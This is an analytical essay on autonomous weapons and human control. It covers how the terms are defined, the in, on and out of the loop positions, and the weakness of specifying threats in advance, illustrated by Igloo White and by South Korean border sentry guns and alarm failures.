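# Autonomous weapons and human control over threats that cannot be fully anticipated

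## What an autonomous weapon is, and what it is to control one

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Guns that protect warships against missiles can work this way, as can some air defences, border sentry guns and loitering munitions (expendable drones that circle over an area before diving onto a target). Militaries have had the simplest of these weapons for decades. In *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told diplomats that at least 30 states already had defensive systems that could work this way. The convention restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects, and governments have argued about autonomous weapons under it for more than ten years. Anews' *UN sees progress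 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the convention's members agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on the subject, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

In the debate over autonomous weapons, the "critical functions" are selecting a target and applying force to it. A weapon can do many other things by itself without being autonomous in this sense. Torpedoes and missiles have steered themselves after launch for over 70 years, and software now finds possible targets, tracks them and times the shot. A person still chooses a homing missile's target, because the missile's seeker has a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter and search, so whoever launches the missile fires it at a particular target.

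Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons can be very similar. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that attack radars: the HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar's emissions, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars. Scharre classes the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous, and the distinction would hold even if both used the same sensor and targeting algorithm. The difference is that the person who launches a HARM has chosen a particular radar, while the person who launches a Harpy has chosen only an area and a type of target, and the munition finds the specific radar.

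### Why the definitions differ

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American development and use of these weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition said "human operator", according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 edition drops "human", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variations of the same idea in the definitions of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and notes that it is broad enough to include quite mundane platforms. Campaigners emphasize what triggers the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint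 statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes weapons that select and attack targets by processing sensor data instead of acting on human input.

Britain once used a much narrower definition. A 2017 Ministry of Defence publication, since withdrawn, reserved "fully autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Watts endorsed two criticisms of that wording, that it set a standard machines might never meet and that it departed from the definitions of many other states. The 2017 publication called the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, an "automated" weapon. Under the American definition, the Phalanx in its automatic mode is an autonomous weapon with a supervising operator. A government that uses the 2017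 definition can therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owns.

Watts attributes such differences to self-interest, since each party defines the terms to suit itself. That is probably part of the explanation, but the terms would confuse even people with no stake in the definitions. English speakers tend to use "automatic" for simple devices that react when something crosses a threshold, such as a toaster, a mine or an old mechanical thermostat. They use "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. "Autonomous" sometimes means a system that learns or adapts, and sometimes only a complicated rule-following system that pursues a goal. Scharre finds no clear boundaries between these categories.

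He also argues that the scale measures the wrong thing. In the CNAS presentation he separates three dimensions of autonomy: how the person and the machine share the work, how sophisticated the machine is, and which task it performs. A toaster and a mine are about equally simple, and the difference that matters between them is the task. A weapon can likewise be crude and still choose its own targets, while a highly sophisticated one can wait for permission every time. (The American directive leaves mines out of its scope altogether, so even a definition built on the task has exceptions that somebody had to write in.)

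The American directive is also difficult to apply because it defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon *can* do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users *intend*, which is to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each attack. The Altius could therefore count as autonomous because of its capacity, or as semi-autonomous because of its reported use. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior officials to review weapons that have both modes,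 unless an exemption applies.

The phrase "specific target group" is also imprecise. The directive allows "a particular formation of enemy tanks" and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. If they may, the drones would be determining which tanks belonged to the group the commander approved. In 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

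Outsiders have a more basic problem because they can seldom see what the operator did. Watts, who has catalogued air defences and loitering munitions from public material, says it is generally impossible to tell from such material whether a system counts as autonomous, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

The commonest way to describe that part is by the person's place in a "loop" of decision and action.

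A person is *in the loop* when the weapon waits for their approval before each attack. The Switchblade 300, a backpack-portable American loitering munition weighing about 2.5 kilograms, works this way, according to its manufacturer. Its software recognises and tracks objects, but the operator must approve the strike and can call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into the area.

A person is *out of the loop* when the weapon acts and nobody can intervene in time. The standard example is the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. A newer example may be the V2U, a Russian munition described by Ukrainian intelligence. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved.

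Between these positions, a person can be *on the loop*, watching a weapon that can attack without approval and stopping it if something goes wrong. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an example. The Royal Navy rotates these guns among its ships as a short-range defence against anti-ship missiles. Watts's description of the gun, and of autonomous weapons generally, suggests the following sequence. People first set the parameters, including the profile of an object that counts as a target. The crew then switches on the automatic mode, after which the gun needs no further action from anyone. It detects an approaching object, identifies it as a match for the profile, tracks it and fires. It can reportedly track up to six targets at a time. Because the gun does not pause for approval at any step after activation, a supervisor who does nothing has in effect let the attack go ahead.

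The supervisor keeps the power to interrupt. Scharre told the diplomats in 2015 that operators of defensive systems of this type also have physical access to the weapon, so they can disable it by hand if a command to cease fire fails. States accept this arrangement because rockets and missiles may arrive too fast, and in too great a number, for people to handle one at a time. The US Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from the senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they attack only equipment and not people.

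Some specialists would stop using the image of a loop. Michael Horowitz argued in War on the Rocks in May 2025 that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the emphasis should be on the judgment of the person who authorises force before the weapon is deployed. He has a point about homing missiles, which nobody supervises in flight. But his proposal also moves the human contribution to a moment when the particular target may still be unknown, and the loop terms make that clear.

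Officials do not use the terms consistently either. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person *initiates* the action. For Scharre, it is enough that the machine waits for a person's approval. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report that appeared as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present, but a reader who heard only the official's response would not know that a change is expected.

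### Three things to control

"Control" is as ambiguous as "autonomous", because a military may want to control three different things. It may want to control the *threat*, which means stopping the attack it faces. It may want to control the *weapon*, so that the machine does what its users intend and stops when they want it to. And it may want to control the *decision to use force*, so that a person who understands the situation judges whether to attack a particular target.

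An invented example shows how these come apart. A warship carries an automatic gun, and on three nights a missile flies towards it.

On the first night the gun is in automatic mode and destroys the missile. The crew learns afterwards that a software fault had made the gun treat every approaching object as hostile, and that the stop command did not work. The ship controlled the threat, but nobody controlled the weapon or judged the target. On the second night, after engineers have repaired the gun, it behaves exactly as the crew expects and would shut down at once on command. But the missile follows a path that the target profile does not cover, and it hits the ship. The crew controlled the weapon but not the threat, and because the gun was still selecting its own targets, the crew had also left each targeting decision to it. On the third night the captain insists on approving every shot.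 An officer studies the missile's track, correctly judges it hostile and gives permission to fire, but the aiming mechanism jams and the gun fires into empty sea. A person made the decision, but the crew controlled neither the weapon nor the threat.

A defender of automatic modes could object to the second night's verdict, because the captain decided to switch the mode on, and on Horowitz's view that is the decision that counts. Whether a decision about a class of targets can stand in for a decision about each of them is a large part of the dispute over "meaningful human control", the contested standard for how much human understanding, judgment and power to intervene the use of force requires. The example does not settle that question, but it shows that success against one object of control is poor evidence about the others. A crew may not control its gun even if the gun has shot down every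 missile so far.

### Prediction and correction

Scharre defines an operator's effective control of an autonomous system, such as a weapon, in terms of two abilities, prediction and correction. Prediction is the ability to say accurately what the system will do in the environment where it is working, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that the operator can use it only where it will behave as intended. Correction is the ability to put the system right when it departs from the operator's intentions. Scharre's analysis is about safety, and he deliberately sets aside the legal and moral questions that the word "meaningful" raises.

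The loop positions differ mainly in how much time they leave for correction. The Switchblade waits for approval before it attacks, so a badly chosen target does no harm as long as the operator has enough information to recognise the mistake and does not approve by reflex. The Phalanx keeps operating while its supervisor notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, chooses a remedy and gets the command through. The Harpy's operators cannot correct a mistake until the next mission.

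Suppose that an officer needs six seconds to see that a gun has picked out a friendly aircraft, understand the error and press the stop button. If the gun takes a minute to open fire, even a crew that understands it badly can save the aircraft. If it takes three seconds, pressing the button can only protect the next aircraft. To save the first, someone would have had to foresee, before activating the gun, that it might confuse such an aircraft with a missile, and either leave it switched off or clear the sky. It follows from Scharre's account, though he does not put it in those words, that as the time for correction shrinks, the operator's control has to come increasingly from prediction. He makes a similar point about cars when he says that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in fast, dense traffic only "the illusion of control".

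The American definition of a supervised weapon includes the same condition, that operators must be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that acts too fast for its supervisor to step in by then does not meet the definition, even if it has a stop button.

Correction is still useful at high speed because it can end a run of bad attacks after the first one. This limits the damage potential, which is the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops. Designers can also build in some correction beforehand. The US directive requires a weapon to break off or request further instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. But such a limit relies on the prediction that nothing the weapon might wrongly attack will be within those bounds.

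People who use a fast weapon therefore have to rely on predicting what it will do, which is difficult. Scharre warns against calling complex systems simply "unpredictable", because most of them behave well under most conditions. But nobody can test every condition, and as a system grows more complex, its users become less sure where it will fail. In war, the conditions also include an opponent who is looking for the case that the designers missed. To predict what the weapon will do, its crew needs a fair idea of the threats it will face.

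The problem therefore lies with the people who buy and deploy these weapons, and with their security culture, the shared beliefs and routines by which an organisation decides what counts as a threat and as a response to it. Do military and security organisations that believe threats can be described in advance adopt autonomous weapons because of that belief? And can anyone keep such a weapon under control when it faces a threat that nobody described?

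## The assumption that threats can be specified in advance

Anyone who writes the target profile for an automatic gun assumes that planners can describe the dangerous attacks beforehand, that sensors will detect those attacks, and that a response fixed in advance will stop them. Together, these beliefs can be called the controllability assumption.

1. Planners can list the threats that matter.
2. Sensors can recognise each of these threats when it comes.
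3. Planners can fix a suitable response to each threat beforehand.
4. Therefore a machine can carry out the response without a person judging each case.

The argument that threats can be specified in advance seems strongest at sea. Radar can pick out objects flying at a warship at the speed of a missile, and so few of these are harmless that the crew would want to shoot at nearly all of them. Even some opponents of autonomous weapons do not contest this case. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) called for a ban on weapons that select human targets, but she set aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an approaching uncrewed device. Most of the threats that armies and police forces worry about are harder to specify than a missile.

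### What planners can know

Designers build a defence around a reference scenario, the attack they want the defence to stop. The quality of the scenario depends on what they can know about the enemy.

An officer protecting a base may know from her records that mortar rounds land most weeks, usually at night and from the same hills. She can then estimate how many to expect next month and how many interceptors to buy. This is *risk*, where people know the possibilities and can put probabilities on them. She may also know that the enemy has bought small drones but never used them. This is *uncertainty*, because she can describe a drone attack, and engineers can build a gun to stop it, but she has no basis for saying how likely one is. The enemy may also attack in a way that nobody at the base has thought of, which she cannot include in a list of threats.

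A machine can deal with mortars, and it may deal with drones if somebody will pay for a defence that might never fire. But it has no rule for an attack that nobody imagined. It either does nothing or classifies the attack as a threat on its list and responds accordingly. A sentry might not understand the attack either, but he can notice that something is odd and alert somebody.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made a version of these distinctions famous when reporters asked what information could justify attacking Iraq. He spoke of "known knowns", "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". The Conversation's *The geopolitics of risk* treats his answer as an argument for war, in which the lack of evidence about Iraqi weapons became a reason to act. Daase and Kessler (2007), in *Knowns and Unknowns in the 'War on Terror'*, consider knowledge and its absence equally important to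 political decisions. They separate four kinds of danger (threats, risks, catastrophes and ignorance) and examine how people use different notions of probability to judge the size of each and assign responsibility for it. They also add a category that Rumsfeld left out. E-International Relations' *Deterring Terrorists and Deterring States*, a student essay on their article, describes it as "unknown knowns", things that people could know but would prefer not to.

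Planners may leave an attack off the list of threats because they could not imagine it, or because somebody warned them about it and they did not want to listen. More imagination would help only in the first case.

Another weakness of the officer's mortar records is that they describe an enemy who had not yet met her interceptors. Suchman points out that opponents in combat "work hard and ingeniously" to find and defeat assumptions about how they will behave, which people rarely do in the settings where automation has succeeded. A list of threats can therefore be accurate when the planners finish it and become less accurate because the defence works. The defence is still useful, since the enemy has lost a cheap way of attacking and has to find another, but the planners should not expect last year's frequencies to hold.

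### A threat that everyone could describe

The American attempt to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail shows that planners can list the right threats in advance and still fail to recognise them. North Vietnam used the trail, which ran through southern Laos, to supply its forces in the South. *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of the historian Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), describes Igloo White, the US Air Force operation that tried to stop this traffic between 1967 and 1972.

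Thousands of sensors, disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings, lay along the trail and detected engine noise, body heat, movement and the smell of urine. A signal appeared as a moving white "worm" on a map display in a command centre in Thailand, where computers calculated the worm's direction and speed. The centre radioed the coordinates to patrolling jets, whose computers guided them to the right square of the map. The central computers could also release the bombs. The process normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

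The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. But in 1971 a Senate subcommittee noted that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of trucks, bags of urine and other decoys, and then to use the trail while the bombs fell on empty jungle. Even on the official figures, Edwards estimates that destroying a truck cost around $100,000, while the truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand at most. The Americans also lost an estimated 300 to 400 aircraft in the operation. In 1972 the communists still mounted a major offensive with tanks and artillery inside South Vietnam.

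The planners' reference scenario was accurate, because trucks did come. But the sensors detected noise, heat and smell, all of which the guerrillas could produce without a truck. Igloo White was not strictly an autonomous weapon, since technicians watched the displays and pilots flew the aircraft, but these people could not correct the error because they relied on the same sensor display. Officials also had good reason to doubt their success, which makes this a clear example of an unknown known. Daylight reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecked trucks, and the official explanation was that the Vietcong had dragged them into the jungle overnight.

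Civilians are harder to define than trucks. Suchman argues that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, and that the law of war does not supply one. On her reading, the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. She also doubted in 2016 that sensors could make the necessary distinctions. That objection may be weaker now because image recognition has improved a great deal, but the legal argument does not depend on image quality, since even a perfect picture of a man with a spade on a road does not reveal whether he is planting a bomb or mending a ditch.

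Outsiders have little chance of checking how well recognition works in practice. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* notes that neither the US Department of Defense nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess their software for predicting threats and choosing targets. The article instead cites an investigation of predictive policing by The Markup, which found that fewer than 1 percent of predictions matched reported crimes. Predicting where a burglary will happen is different from identifying an object in front of a sensor, so the figure is weak evidence about guns. But it shows how much a vendor's promises can differ from what outsiders find when the records are open.

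### Orders and programs

Armies already run on rules written in advance, but Suchman thinks giving those rules to a machine is a large step because soldiers and programs follow rules differently. Suppose an officer who is worried about raiders orders soldiers to stop anyone who crosses a border fence at night. A soldier who sees a lost child, or a deserter with his hands up, understands that the order was not about them. According to Suchman, military rules depend on this kind of understanding. Nobody can know the precise conditions of combat beforehand, so the people who write the rules leave them somewhat vague and rely on soldiers to work out how they apply. A program needs unambiguous conditions for each action. If its designers forgot about the child, the weapon's instruction to stop anyone who crosses would apply to the child too.

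One objection is that software which learns from examples does not need a written rule for every case. It might well tell a child from a raider although nobody had described that particular child. Suchman anticipated this, arguing that learning programs still depend on data in formats that people have specified. That is true, but a program that accepts only one format can still sort new cases correctly. A better reply is that somebody still has to choose the training examples, the categories and the action that goes with each category. This person makes those choices before the event, as the officer did when writing the order, but unlike the officer cannot count on a soldier to notice what they left out.

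Planners also need a way to check whether their premises are true. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas examined the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Suchman draws on his distinction between correctness and reliability. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires. To be reliable in use, it must also be able to assess whether the conditions in which the specification applies hold. Engineers can check correctness with simulations, but to establish reliability they need repeated trials in conditions close to the real ones, or experience of the system in use, and nobody can stage a nuclear war to test a missile shield. Suchman gives this as one reason why the United States abandoned the initiative, though the end of the Cold War was presumably also a major reason. A navy can test a ship's gun by firing practice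 targets at it, which is another reason the argument is strongest at sea.

### Closed worlds

Machines reliably follow fixed rules in factories. In an interview published as AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, Suchman explained that robots have succeeded in effectively closed worlds, such as the assembly line and the Amazon warehouse. Engineers arrange these places so that the robot meets only what it can handle, and they keep people there to fill the gaps. She and Jutta Weber, a scholar of science and technology, take a similar view of weapons in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016). They treat military automation as the effect of "world-making practices" in which other people can and should intervene, rather than as an inevitable advance. In her Geneva briefing, Suchman concludes that designers can make an autonomous system reliable only to the extent that they can specify, engineer and stabilise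 its surroundings, and that they cannot do this in combat.

Militaries sometimes close off an area. They can clear the airspace around a ship or forbid everyone to enter a strip of land, and then almost anything that moves there is suspect. But unlike a warehouse manager, who has authority over everyone in the warehouse, an army has no authority over the enemy. It can keep most civilians out of the strip, though the people who farmed there lose the use of their land, but the enemy will enter on purpose, by whichever route the sensors cover worst. An army can therefore guard a closed area against accidents much more easily than against attacks.

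People can also treat the world as closed without having closed it, which is Edwards's subject. He borrowed the term "closed world" from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who applied it to plays set in a walled city or a castle, where the action consists of attempts to break in or get out. Edwards thinks American leaders came to see the whole globe this way during the Cold War, as a single stage for a single conflict. He uses "closed-world discourse" for the language, technologies and practices that supported the vision of centrally controlled, automated military power. Computers contributed to this vision by making it practical to run very large control systems from one place and by encouraging people to think of world politics as a system that experts could manage.

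Igloo White belonged to this world, as did SAGE, a network of computerised centres for defending the United States against Soviet attack. In his notes on Edwards's book, Talbott (1997) highlights its judgement that SAGE's automatic control was "largely an illusion", because the formal procedures kept running into complications that nobody had put into the system. Edwards calls the closed world a "leaky container", which its builders had to keep patching. Talbott also recounts that when a White House aide told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, that the war was doomed, McNamara reportedly told him to provide data he could put in the computer, not poetry.

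Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, finds this 1960s attitude again in recent Pentagon programmes that aim at a complete, real-time picture of the battlefield. She argues that their designers treat the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise from which they can extract a clear signal. She objects that the ambiguity is often part of the situation itself. If a man belongs to a militia on some days and drives a taxi on others, a clearer signal will not reduce him to one role.

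### Wild cards

The planners discussed so far expect too little, but others try to anticipate everything. In *Expanding technosecurity culture*, Weber traces their methods to the nuclear strategists of the Cold War, above all Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and nobody could test one, so the strategists wrote scenarios and reasoned from those. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn worked through every first and second strike he could think of, however unlikely, and reckoned with hundreds of millions of deaths. He told critics who found this bizarre that unfortunate decisions had usually come from a lack of imagination.

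Kahn's successors work with "wild cards", events that planners consider unlikely but devastating. FESTOS, a security research project funded by the European Union, presented its wild cards as short stories. In one of them, a swarm of artificial insects stings an eleven-year-old girl on her father's organic farm. The researchers wanted to identify how criminals and terrorists might use new technologies. The American commission of inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 had encouraged this kind of thinking by urging the security services to make imagination routine.

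Weber contrasts these exercises with Kahn's scenarios, which, however wild, involved one identifiable opponent. Today's planners face dangers that are vague, varied and changing, and once they stop using likelihood to decide which ones to list, the list has no end. Weber argues that the more risks people identify and class as unlimited, the more plausible it seems to demand the greatest possible prevention. The threats are imaginative, but the remedies are usually more surveillance and more technology. She calls the result a "technosecurity culture", in which people understand security mainly as something that technology provides, and a military habit of identifying, tracking and targeting has spread to civilian life. Her example from New York is a police system, developed with Microsoft, that combined 3,000 cameras, 1,600 radiation detectors and more than a hundred licence-plate scanners.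 She includes automated monitoring and "individualized targeting" among the tools that people now regard as suitable against unforeseeable risks.

The process also reinforces itself, because collecting more information about risks makes people aware of more sources of risk. Weber adds that funding for security research increased the number of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, and so increased the danger that somebody would steal a pathogen or let one escape.

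Weber's account persuasively describes how officials talk and what they buy. It is weaker on causes because she does not check whether agencies that imagine fewer threats also buy less. Imagining unlikely attacks may still be useful. Few people before 2001 had planned for hijackers who would fly airliners into buildings, and a security service that had considered the idea might have read the warning signs differently. Weber's criticism applies best when the exercise leads only to buying more sensors. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, note that military policymakers also use invented futures and war games to inform real decisions, so the practice is not confined to the police.

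### Opposite beliefs, the same purchase

Weber's argument makes it hard to explain autonomous weapons by the controllability assumption. An organisation that thinks it can list the threats has a reason to buy an autonomous weapon to deal with them. An organisation that thinks the threats are endless also has a reason to buy one, since people cannot watch everything at once. If both are equally likely to buy, the purchase is no evidence of what the buyers believed. If every purchase were counted in favour of the thesis, whatever the buyers had said, no purchase could count against it, and the thesis would not explain any of them.

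One response is to separate what buyers believe from what the weapon needs. A gun with a target profile can only engage threats that fit the profile and that its sensors can detect, even if its buyer also fears artificial insects. Weber gives a reason to think that unlimited fears turn into limited lists in practice. She finds that imagination becomes bureaucratic in the everyday work of security agencies, and that scenario testing often means recombining scenarios the agency already has. Officials may therefore prepare for familiar scenarios even when they sincerely believe that anything could happen.

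This preserves the claim that people who rely on an autonomous weapon also rely on the controllability assumption, whether or not they realise it, but not the claim that organisations adopt such weapons *because* they believe the assumption. To support the second claim, a historian would need evidence from before the purchase, such as planning papers showing which attacks the buyers considered and which they dismissed.

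It may also be wrong to call the purchases the same. Most of Weber's examples are cameras, databases and biometric border checks, which help an agency find threats it cannot yet identify. An automatic gun is better suited to an agency that thinks it already knows what the threats are. If this difference is real, agencies that fear unlimited threats would mainly buy surveillance, while the belief that threats can be listed in advance would lead agencies to buy weapons. But surveillance and weapons are hard to keep separate in practice, because an agency that already has a network of sensors needs only to connect a gun to it.

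### What soldiers would say

Soldiers might feel they already know this, since officers still read Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote two centuries ago about "friction", the mass of small difficulties that make real war unlike war on paper. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of research on machine learning, contrasts his view of tactics as an art with the more scientific and probabilistic approach of the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, and associates the German military with Clausewitz and the American with Jomini. That might suggest that the controllability assumption is more readily accepted in the United States, but the contrast is very broad, and an officer who likes calculation can still allow a margin for surprise.

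The Pentagon has justified autonomy by arguing that weapons will face situations nobody can predict. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for 2011 to 2036, which Suchman quotes, distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones by their ability to pursue goals "in unpredictable situations". Its planners were hardly assuming that they could list every threat. Suchman replies that a machine cannot provide what they wanted, because it can direct itself only in situations that have been specified in advance, and unpredictable ones cannot be. She may be right about the machine, but buyers can still want autonomy because they distrust lists of threats, even if they are mistaken about what they are getting.

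Other buyers may expect the machine to fail fairly often and want it as one layer of defence among several. A ship's short-range gun makes sense on these terms. It is needed only when a missile has got past all the defences further out, so anyone who buys one for that purpose must accept that those defences can fail.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that a base has three layers of defence, that each stops 80 percent of the attacks that reach it, and that the layers fail independently. An attack succeeds only if all three layers fail, so the probability of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 attacks in 1,000. This is an excellent result, and buyers can expect it without believing that any single layer is reliable, since each fails one time in five.

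Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks take a form that none of the designers had considered, and that all three layers miss them. About 8 of the other 950 still get through, so the total rises to about 58. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind only reduces it to about 52, because the new layer misses the same 50. Layers protect a base when they fail independently, but they do much less when their designers all worked from the same reference scenario, because they then miss the same attacks.

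A layer that does not depend on the list would help with those 50 attacks, such as soldiers near enough to respond when something unexpected comes over the fence. Buyers who expected to be surprised would pay to keep the soldiers there after the guns arrived, but those who trusted the list would be tempted to send them elsewhere and count the saving as one of the gun's advantages.

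## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

South Korea and Israel have both installed remotely fired guns along a fenced border, and both have treated sensors as a reason to keep fewer soldiers there. According to public evidence, a person still decides when these guns fire, so the two borders are a better test of the controllability assumption than of machine autonomy.

### From detection to fire

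A sentry gun sits on a motorised mount and uses cameras and a computer to find targets. Samsung Techwin, a South Korean defence company, developed one of the best-known models, the SGR-A1, with Korea University.

A thermal camera detects a warm object at up to four kilometres by day and about half that at night. The software must then classify it, at least well enough to tell a person from a deer. A laser rangefinder measures the distance, and the mount keeps the gun on the target as it moves. The gun then requests a password and checks the reply by voice recognition. If no correct reply comes within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets, or use a machine gun or grenade launcher. An operator can speak to the intruder through the gun's audio system and can override the machine.

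Such a gun is an autonomous weapon if it can fire after the challenge without waiting for human approval, and whether it waits may depend only on a setting. DoDAAM, another South Korean company, sells the Super aEgis II, a turret that can lock on to a person three kilometres away and fire automatically. The company says that all its customers have set it to wait for human confirmation. They could presumably change the setting back, and people outside the fence would not know until the gun fired.

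A border is the easiest place to use a sentry gun. The gun does not move, so its designers can survey the ground in front of it and find the reeds and blind spots. It can get power and data through a cable. Most importantly, almost nobody is allowed to be there, so the software only has to distinguish people from animals. The SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer between the two Koreas, as an enemy. In a town, the software would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, which Suchman thinks no program can do.

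The zone is 248 kilometres long and four wide, with mines, tank traps and combat troops on both sides. South Korean soldiers enter it, and in September 2026 mines injured three of them as they cleared a route for a joint inspection with the United Nations Command, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans border guard brigades*. Officers can give their own soldiers the password, but civilians and deserters who cross because they want to live in the South have no way of knowing it. Associated Press (2022) describes defections across the zone as rare, but to spare a defector, the gun would have to recognise that somebody was surrendering, which is much harder than recognising a person.

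### What the SGR-A1 could do

The South Korean government began funding the SGR-A1 in 2003, and the developers had prototypes by 2006. Shin Hyun-don of the defence ministry said the goal was for a robot system to take over the guard and observation work that soldiers did at the front. South Korea has about half as many soldiers as the North, which may have made a gun that cost about $200,000 attractive.

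Accounts differ on whether the finished gun can fire on its own. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a manual mode, in which a soldier fires the gun, and a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Several large news organisations also described the gun as autonomous. But in 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

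Both accounts could be true if the prototype had an automatic mode that the company removed or locked before delivery. The company also had a commercial reason to play down the feature once it became controversial. The project is highly classified, and no public information resolves the question. Reporters described guns on the border in 2010, but the number is unknown. The SGR-A1 is the standard example of a robot sentry in debates about autonomous weapons, but it is weak evidence about how autonomous sentries perform because nobody outside the project can show that it was ever used autonomously.

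### Alarms that guards had learned to ignore

Much more is on record about South Korea's border sensors. In 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed several rows of barbed wire, and South Korean troops learned that he had crossed when he knocked on the door of their barracks. The camera at the guard post was not working. The Korea Times (2012) reported that the defence minister apologised and promised to introduce a "scientific guard system" sooner, at a cost of about 150 billion won ($135 million). Yang reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the ministry promoted it as a perfect system that could defend the front line even with fewer troops.

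The system was in place by about 2016. In roughly five years it had 2,749 malfunctions and errors, or about three every two days. Between February and June 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, South Korea's top military command, analysed its alarms and found that each company outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average. A bird landing on the fence or a strong wind could trigger one. Yang adds that the Joint Chiefs wanted to justify buying a replacement, so they had a reason to make the old system look bad.

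One alarm every four and a half minutes comes to 320 a day, or nearly 117,000 a year. If one person a year really crosses at a particular outpost, which is probably a large overestimate, a guard there who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99.999 percent of the time. Even if the Joint Chiefs exaggerated the alarm rate tenfold, he would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Users of a system like this learn to dismiss its alarms, which is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

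Two crossings in 2020 exposed other weaknesses. In July a defector returned to the North by water from Ganghwa Island, in the west. Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* reports that surveillance equipment recorded him seven times, but sentries took him for debris floating in the river. In November a former gymnast weighing about 50 kilograms jumped the fence at Goseong, in the east, and the alarm did not sound. Asia Economy's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* adds that nobody had inspected the system since its installation.

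The Joint Chiefs' inquiry into a crossing on 16 February 2021 provides the clearest example of guards dismissing an alarm. A North Korean man in a diving suit came ashore near Goseong at about 1:05 a.m. after swimming for about six hours. Coastal cameras recorded him five times in the next 33 minutes, and the system sounded two alarms. An official said that a soldier adjusting the computer took one alarm for an error, according to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021). Another soldier was on a work call and missed the other alarm.

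The man then crawled under the beach fence through a drain the unit did not know about. After the July crossing, the authorities had ordered coastal units to check their drains by August. The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times, but military failed* (2021) reports that investigators found three drains missing from the list. Shortly after 4 a.m., cameras on another fence recorded the man three more times without triggering an alarm. A guard finally noticed him at 4:16, but the rapid-alert system notified key departments only 31 minutes later, according to Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times (Summary)*. Soldiers caught the man, who wanted to defect, at 7:27.

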